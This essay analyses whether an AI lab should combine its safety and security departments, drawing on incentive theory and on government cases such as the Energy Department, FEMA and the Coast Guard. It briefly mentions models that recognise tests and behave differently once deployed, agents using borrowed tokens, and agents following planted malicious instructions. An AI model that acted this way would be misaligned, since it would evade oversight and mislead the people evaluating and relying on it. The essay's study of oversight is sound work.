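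The evidence on what stops people from reporting is suggestive but limited. Johnson drew on projects in Europe and North America when he wrote that elaborate reporting schemes seldom succeed if employees fear retribution or prosecution, but he gave no figures. He also cited work in which people who had reported breaches of security policy felt that little changed afterwards. *Learning from safety science* (2025), an article on reporting in cybersecurity, lists under-reporting, a lack of channels and uncertainty about what to report among the field's problems.

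Fear is therefore only part of the problem, and a joint desk would help with some of the other parts. Staff could report to one place without having to decide whether they had seen a fault or an attack. The desk could also tell them what happened to their report, which Johnson says some companies do with tracking systems.

But it could easily make the fear worse. Suppose a lab's staff see signs of ten attacks over several years. The number the lab discovers depends on how many the staff report and how many of those reports the desk recognises as attacks. The percentages below are invented.

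| Desk | Signs that staff report | Reported attacks that the desk recognises | Attacks found out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 80% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Security | 30% | 90% | 2.7 |
| Joint, and staff trust it | 70% | 80% | 5.6 |
| Joint, and staff fear it | 30% | 80% | 2.4 |

A trusted joint desk finds about twice as many attacks as the security desk, although it is slightly worse at recognising them. If staff come to see it as a branch of security, it finds fewer attacks than the security desk and receives reports of far fewer faults than the safety desk. With these figures, the joint desk finds more attacks than the security desk only if staff report more than about 34% of what they see. Reporting could fall below that level within a week if the lab used the joint desk to catch someone leaking to a journalist.

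OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over how they handled sensitive information could also discourage engineers from reporting their own mistakes. An engineer deciding whether to admit to using a borrowed token might not care which office had investigated the researchers.

The law gives such an engineer little help. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic danger or violations of the law, which is different from admitting their own mistakes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of people the law protects. The penalty for violating these protections is $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The EU Code lists "not retaliating" as one sign of a healthy company, but this too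 concerns people who report information about serious risks to the authorities.

A lab would therefore have to make its own promise, and the FAA's rules are a good model because they don't require investigators to ignore a violation. The lab could agree not to use a report against the person who filed it, while still letting security staff investigate the same event from logs and other evidence. If they proved that the engineer had borrowed a token, the lab would record the violation but impose no penalty, as long as the engineer had reported it promptly and hadn't meant any harm. The waiver would not apply to deliberate wrongdoing, so filing a report would not protect a thief.

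The promise would be hard to keep in a small organisation. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only one engineer may have been using a particular agent on a particular night, so removing the name would hide little from colleagues. The desk's staff should therefore not carry out leak investigations or report to the person who runs them. If investigators want to unseal a name, someone outside both offices, such as a senior lawyer, should decide. The lab should publish the grounds for unsealing in advance, with examples, because its staff can't tell as easily as a pilot whether the promise covers them.

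An outside body could protect reporters better by collecting reports from several labs, which would make individuals harder to identify. It would also see when the same strange behaviour appeared at two companies. But it couldn't pause an agent or save a log that was about to be deleted, so each lab would still need its own staff to respond in the first few hours.

A lab can check fairly easily whether its staff trust the incident reporting desk. Its monitoring software will detect some of the incidents that employees also notice, such as an agent using a borrowed token. The lab can calculate the share of these incidents that employees reported without knowing the software had already caught them. If that share falls from 60% to 20% in the months after a leak investigation, the drop is a rough measure of how much the investigation discouraged reporting.

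## When the functions share one chief and one budget, does one crowd out the other?

A manager who runs both safety and security can neglect one of them without deciding to. Economists have a simple model of how this happens, but real cases are harder to interpret. Two American agencies shifted effort from accidents to attackers around the time they joined a security department, though the attacks of September 2001 explain much of the shift. The US Department of Energy used an arrangement closer to what a lab might adopt, and its safety oversight was weak for reasons that had little to do with security.

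### A manager with two jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how a company should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure some of them better than others. In a simple version of their model, a manager puts effort e₁ into one task and e₂ into another. Bonuses, promotion and praise together are worth a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ to the manager. Effort also has a cost, such as tiredness and lost evenings, which depends only on the total. The manager therefore chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise

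a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ − C(e₁ + e₂).

If the manager moves an hour from the second task to the first, the reward changes by a₁ − a₂ and the manager works no harder. So if a₁ is even slightly larger than a₂, the manager gains by moving every hour to the first task. With rewards of 1 and 0.9, for example, the second task gets no time at all, though its reward is only 10% lower.

The manager here may neglect the larger risk despite knowing exactly which one it is, whereas the danger in the earlier budget example was that the owner would confuse the two.

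Few managers would go that far, partly because ten hours on one task are more tiring than five hours on each of two. Suppose the cost is instead

½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁e₂,

where k measures how much work on one task makes work on the other harder. If k is 0, the tasks don't compete at all, as if each had its own manager. If k is 1, the cost depends only on total effort and the first version of the model returns. In between, as long as both tasks get some effort, the manager's best choices are

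e₁ = (a₁ − k·a₂)/(1 − k²) and e₂ = (a₂ − k·a₁)/(1 − k²).

With the same rewards of 1 and 0.9, the results are as follows.

| How much the tasks compete (k) | Effort on the better-rewarded task | Effort on the other task | Other task's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 26% |
| 0.9 or more | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

Moving down the table, the second task loses little at first and then almost everything. A chief with a strong deputy for each function is probably near the top, and one who tries to settle every question personally is nearer the bottom. The tasks can also help each other, which makes k negative. If one monitoring system makes it easier to catch both intruders and misbehaving models, a single manager has a reason to do more of both jobs.

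Rewarding both tasks equally is difficult if nobody can measure one of them, because a large bonus based on a poor measure mostly rewards luck. This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why a company might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure some of the work well. Similarly, paying teachers according to test scores gives them less reason to encourage curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

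The other remedy is to give the tasks the company measures well to one person, with strong incentives, and the tasks it measures badly to another, on a steady salary. This is a reasonable argument against a single chief, but it divides work by how easy it is to measure, which may not match the division between safety and security.

### Which risk is easiest to measure in a lab?

A lab can easily count the computers it has updated, the staff who fell for a fake email and the hired hackers who got in, but these numbers mostly measure precautions. It is much harder to know whether anyone has stolen the weights, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. A year without a known theft may mean that security was good or that nobody noticed a theft.

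Misuse may well be easier to track than accidents. A lab can count blocked requests and closed accounts every day, and test how often people get past its filters. Victims and journalists also complain when the filters fail.

Misalignment is probably the hardest to measure. Researchers can record how often a model misbehaves in tests, but the model may recognise the tests. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, warned that models are getting better at recognising them and might behave differently once people are using them, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. A falling rate of bad behaviour could therefore mean that the model has improved or just that it spots tests more often.

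So misalignment work is the most likely to be crowded out in a merged department, and misuse work could displace it as easily as security could. Misuse and misalignment already share the "safety" label in most labs, so this could happen even without a merger. Capabilities research may be a stronger competitor than misuse or security work, because a lab can measure a model's abilities and sell the result.

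A single incident can also suddenly change what gets rewarded. If a foreign government steals a model, the executive in charge will want to be seen preventing the next theft, whatever the bonus scheme was meant to encourage. Something similar happened at several American agencies after the attacks of September 2001.

### The Energy Department's combined office

The US Department of Energy owns nuclear laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites, and contractors run them. Unusually for a federal agency, it regulates the safety of its own nuclear facilities, so it has much the same conflict of interest as an AI lab that decides whether its own models are safe.

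Until August 2006, the Department of Energy had one office mainly for safety and another mainly for security. That month the energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, abolished both and gave most of their work to a new office, known as HSS (Bodman 2006, *Establishment of the Office of Health, Safety and Security*).

The Department of Energy (2006) had fairly practical reasons for a joint office. It was considering remotely operated weapons, and vaults that would use carbon dioxide against intruders, and it wanted safety specialists to assess the risks. It also planned more intensive training for its guards, which would probably cause more injuries such as twisted ankles. A joint office could share training and expertise, and help managers weigh safety and security risks. Its head would be a career official who reported directly to the secretary's office and stayed on when administrations changed.

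Critics expected safety to lose out in the merger. According to *Many Oppose DOE Proposal to Dismantle Office of Environment, Safety and Health*, safety would no longer have its own assistant secretary, and the security office had written the report that called the safety office redundant and ineffective. ISHN reported that Senator Patty Murray called the merger another step to weaken workers' protections. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2006), an independent federal body, took no position on the reorganisation but worried that some safety work might stop or go to offices without the necessary expertise.

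Two years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed HSS's oversight of nuclear safety. Its report, *Nuclear Safety* (2008), found that HSS was not independent enough. HSS had no part in reviewing the safety analysis for new high-hazard facilities and no staff based permanently at the sites. Its head ranked below the heads of the programme offices, which run the department's research, clean-up and weapons work. HSS did not know that 31 of the department's 205 high-hazard facilities lacked a safety analysis that met rules from 2001. HSS and a predecessor office had not inspected 8 of the 22 relevant sites in five years.

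The safety board's worry about lost functions was better founded than the critics' fear of a security takeover. If security had crowded out safety, it should have gained what safety lost, but GAO found that most of those losses went elsewhere. More than 20 posts for nuclear safety experts moved to the programme offices when HSS was formed. GAO blamed nearly all the weaknesses partly on the department's wish to strengthen oversight by those offices, a policy several years older than HSS.

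The programme offices also have work to finish, which gives them a reason to be lenient with their own sites. The Energy Department's experience is therefore a better warning against putting safety under a research executive, as OpenAI did, than against a joint department for safety and security.

GAO's figures for sites with high-hazard nuclear facilities allow a rough check of whether safety work fell after the merger. HSS was created in October 2006, so 2007 was its first full year.

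| Year | Safety inspections | Enforcement notices, letters and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4 | 25 |
| 2005 | 7 | 15 |
| 2006 | 3 | 12 |
| 2007 | 4 | 11 |

Inspections in 2007 were close to the 2000–2006 average of 5 a year. Enforcement had fallen by half before HSS existed and then barely changed. HSS also began tracking violations of new worker safety rules in 2007, so safety gained in one respect. But one year is little evidence, and the number of inspections doesn't show how thorough they were.

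Security did limit public access to safety information. The department had closed its inspection reports to most outsiders after the 2001 attacks, so people living near a site could not read about its safety problems. GAO attributed this partly to fear of attacks, and not to the creation of HSS.

The department called GAO's draft "fundamentally flawed" for judging HSS against GAO's own idea of what such an office should do. The objection has some merit, because GAO had argued for a strong independent safety office since the 1970s and would probably have criticised any arrangement that left so much to the programme offices. But the department agreed with three of GAO's five recommendations.

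### What the department separated in 2014

In 2014 the department split HSS into two offices, and the heads of the new offices explained why in an interview, Jacobson (2014), *DOE's Podonsky, Moury on New Safety/Security Approach*. Glenn Podonsky, who had led HSS, said it had "a natural conflict of interest" because it wrote the department's rules, helped sites follow them and inspected the results. This is a different explanation from the one the split could suggest, which is that combining safety and security had failed.

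After eight years of experience, the department therefore put inspection and enforcement in one office, under Podonsky, and policy and assistance in another, under Matthew Moury. Both offices still covered safety and security. Podonsky's inspectors dealt with nuclear safety, worker safety, physical security and cybersecurity, and continued to report to the secretary.

This is some evidence that a joint office can work, since the department had a convenient opportunity to undo the merger and didn't take it. But the heads of two new offices were unlikely to criticise the offices' design. Podonsky also acknowledged that enforcement was less effective than it could be, because some actions came up to two years after the event. He didn't attribute the delay to combining safety and security.

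### Hurricane Katrina and the Department of Homeland Security

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates American disaster relief. It was independent until March 2003, when it became one of 22 agencies in the new Department of Homeland Security. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. FEMA's response was slow and disorganised, and many people blamed the merger.

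The department showed signs of being preoccupied with attackers. Twelve of the 15 scenarios it had written for officials to plan around were attacks, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and a flu pandemic. In July 2005, a month before Katrina, GAO reported that nearly three-quarters of that year's grant money for first responders was for programmes focused on terrorism. The department had also moved control of disaster-preparation grants out of FEMA.

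But Congress would almost certainly have spent heavily on terrorism after 2001 even if FEMA had stayed independent. Some of the money also helped prepare for other emergencies, since a radio bought for a terrorist attack can be used in a flood. In the same audit, GAO judged that 30 of the 36 abilities the department wanted responders to have would be useful in any kind of disaster.

FEMA's earlier history makes the merger look less important too. The agency was independent when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, and its response was also notoriously slow. The agency improved later in the 1990s under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager, whereas Michael Brown, who led it during Katrina, had little background in the field.

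After Katrina, Congress left FEMA inside the department but returned the preparation work to it, gave its head direct access to the secretary and the president, and limited the department's power to move FEMA's staff and functions elsewhere. FEMA's response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 drew much less criticism. An emergency agency can apparently recover inside a security department if it has better leaders and its staff and functions are better protected, though Sandy was a different storm and the states it hit were better prepared.

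The merger does seem to have caused FEMA's loss of the grants, because only a common superior could have moved a function from FEMA to another office with a memo. The specific danger for a lab is that a chief of safety and security could weaken alignment research without neglecting it, by moving its best engineers to another team after a break-in.

### The Coast Guard's hours at sea

The US Coast Guard rescues people, inspects ships and guards ports, and it records how many hours its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each mission. These records are about the best direct measure available of whether one mission crowds out another. The Coast Guard moved from the Department of Transportation to the Department of Homeland Security on the same day FEMA joined it.

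In 2004 GAO compared the hours for the year to September 2003 with those from before the 2001 attacks. Total hours had grown by more than a third. Port security hours had risen more than tenfold, while search and rescue hours had fallen by about a fifth, so rescue's share of the total fell by roughly two-fifths (0.8/1.35 ≈ 0.59).

The merger didn't start this. The Coast Guard sent ships to guard ports within hours of the attacks, 18 months before it joined the new department. The FBI never joined the Department of Homeland Security, yet in 2002 it reassigned about 500 agents, most of them from drug cases, and sent nearly all of them to counterterrorism. A sudden change in what leaders feared was enough to move people, even without a merger.

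It is also unclear how much harm the shift did. In 2003, the Coast Guard still met its target for saving mariners in distress. Hours are a good measure of attention, but they are a poor measure of results because fewer hours of rescue work may mean less readiness or just fewer boats in trouble.

Ship inspection may have suffered for longer. In 2007 James Card, a retired vice admiral, reviewed the Coast Guard's marine safety work and heard from many people in shipping who thought it had lost expertise and standing to security. In response, the Coast Guard planned to add inspectors. By then the Coast Guard had been in a security department for more than four years, so the merger could have helped make temporary emergency priorities permanent. The figures for 2003 are too early to show whether it did.

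| Organisation | Change in who was in charge | What lost ground | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's HSS | Joint office from 2006 | Independent nuclear safety review | Years of shifting duties to the programme offices |
| FEMA | Joined Homeland Security in 2003 | Control of preparation grants; attention to natural disasters | The 2001 attacks; weak leadership |
| Coast Guard | Joined Homeland Security in 2003 | Rescue hours; perhaps ship inspection | The 2001 attacks |
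| FBI | None | Drug cases | The 2001 attacks |

A lab should take the FBI's row seriously. If thieves stole a frontier model, alignment research would probably lose staff and computing power to security whether the lab had one department or two, though the shift might happen faster in a merged department.

### Two AI institutes drop the word "safety"

In 2025, two government institutes that test AI models changed their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The institutes' published work is better evidence of their priorities than the new names, which some people took as a sign that safety had become a lower priority.

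The British institute's first test results, from May 2024, were mostly about misuse. They covered cyberattacks, knowledge of chemistry and biology, models' ability to act on their own, and how easily users could get past models' refusals. When the government renamed the institute, it announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

But work on misalignment continued and apparently grew, even though the institute's new name might have suggested it would shrink. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The clearest loss was in the study of bias, an unintended harm and therefore a safety concern.

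The American institute had also worked largely on misuse before its name changed. It drafted guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models and worked with its British counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In September 2025, under its new name, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives.

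Testing for planted instructions is ordinary security research, and the old institute had published on the same problem. The attention to China and to political narratives is newer, and the change of president probably explains it better than the change of name. Neither institute had merged two departments, so these cases can't show what a merger does. The number of people and the amount of computing power each institute gives to each risk would be much better evidence than its name or a selection of its papers.

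### Separate teams can lose out too

How much protection a separate budget gives depends on who can cut it, as the Energy Department's history before 2006 illustrates. In 1988 its safety office began placing its own representatives at nuclear sites. According to GAO, one former official recalled that within months their reports helped persuade the department's leaders to shut down some production facilities temporarily. Another recalled that the programme offices and contractors disliked having them there.

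The number of representatives fell from 32 in 1994 to 19 by 1999, when the department abolished the scheme. Officials said, among other reasons, that the representatives' qualifications varied and that contractors received conflicting instructions. They also thought the programme offices' own staff did the job better. Safety had a separate office with its own assistant secretary throughout this period. A separate office could be easier to cut than a joint one, because its opponents can identify what to remove.

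OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, was also separate. OpenAI publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing resources. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute", as Lawfare recounted. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), and competition from security played no part.

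The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If a company's computing power triples every year, it has nine times as much after two years, and 20% of the original amount is about 2% of the new total. OpenAI could have kept the promise and still given the team a small and shrinking share.

A small alignment team might do better if it shared a powerful chief with security. Security officers can usually disconnect a computer or suspend an account at once, and alignment researchers rarely have that authority. Under a shared chief, a worrying test result might lead to a halt within minutes, without waiting for a meeting. The chief could also request money for both functions at once, which might help alignment because few executives want to be responsible for refusing a security request.

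Whether one function crowds out the other depends heavily on who the chief is. The Energy Department insisted that the head of HSS had excellent access to the secretary and at least as much authority as the heads of the earlier offices. GAO didn't dispute this but pointed out that a future head might not have the same access under another administration. A lab that merges its departments because it has one exceptional executive should consider what happens when that person leaves.

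### Protecting the weaker function

Changing how the chief is paid is the safeguard with the smallest downside, and it follows directly from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. If a bonus depends on blocked accounts or updated computers, those numbers will improve and alignment research may suffer. A board could pay the chief a fixed salary and judge the whole job once a year, using evidence from the people who work on each risk. The chief would be slightly less motivated to do the tasks the board can measure.

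A ring-fenced budget, meaning money that managers can't spend on anything else, protects against open cuts. It should be set as a share of the lab's current resources, so that it grows with the lab, and cover computing power and staff as well as cash. Moving any of it should require the board's approval. Otherwise, the chief could keep the budget line intact but spend the money on other work.

The usual objection is that fixed budgets stop a good manager from moving money to the larger risk. A partial ring-fence avoids most of this problem. Take the earlier example, where a lab had 2 units to spend and one risk was four times the other. If each risk is guaranteed a quarter of the budget, a chief who correctly gives the rest to the larger risk ends up with total harm of

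4e^(−1.5) + e^(−0.5) ≈ 1.50,

compared with 1.47 if there were no guarantee. If the chief has confused the two risks, the guarantee limits total harm to 2.65 instead of 3.13. The lab gives up 0.03 when the chief is right and saves 0.48 when the chief is wrong, so it gains on average unless the chief is right about 95% of the time.

Congress tried something similar for the Coast Guard. The law that created the Department of Homeland Security barred the secretary from significantly reducing the Coast Guard's missions, made its commandant report directly to the secretary, and required the department's inspector general to review all the missions every year. In 2003, rescue hours were still well below their old level. The decline began before the law took effect, but a promise to preserve a "mission" is too vague to protect a particular number of hours, so a lab should specify the number in writing.

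Access to the board helps when the chief is the problem. The heads of safety, security and alignment research could each meet the relevant board committee several times a year without the chief. GAO had suggested stronger protection for the head of nuclear safety, including a long fixed term and dismissal only for serious failings. A lab could similarly require the board's consent before anyone dismisses one of these three heads. The directors would still need enough time and knowledge to understand what they heard.

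None of these measures would reveal that a protected team was doing poor work. A lab needs someone else to check the team's work, which was the main theme of Robinson's October 2026 essay in The Atlantic. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so he was criticising a system he had helped to build. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he argued no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted labs to operate more like the nuclear industry, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026).

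OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers. Constantin also reported that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests. So at least one layer was strong enough to stop a release. Robinson worried about what happens when a layer fails, since people inevitably make mistakes.

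Redundancy matters for a merger because two checks are worth much less if one person can override both. Suppose two reviewers each miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time, independently. Both miss it only 1% of the time. Now suppose they share a chief who, 5% of the time, persuades both of them to let a launch go ahead. The chance that the fault gets through rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%.

Hiring a third reviewer under the same chief would reduce this only to about 5%. But if one of the original two reported to the board instead, the inside reviewer would fail 14.5% of the time and the outside one 10%, so the chance of both failing would be about 1.5%. The lab would get most of the benefit of redundancy without hiring anyone, as long as the outside reviewer could see the same evidence and had the authority to stop the launch.
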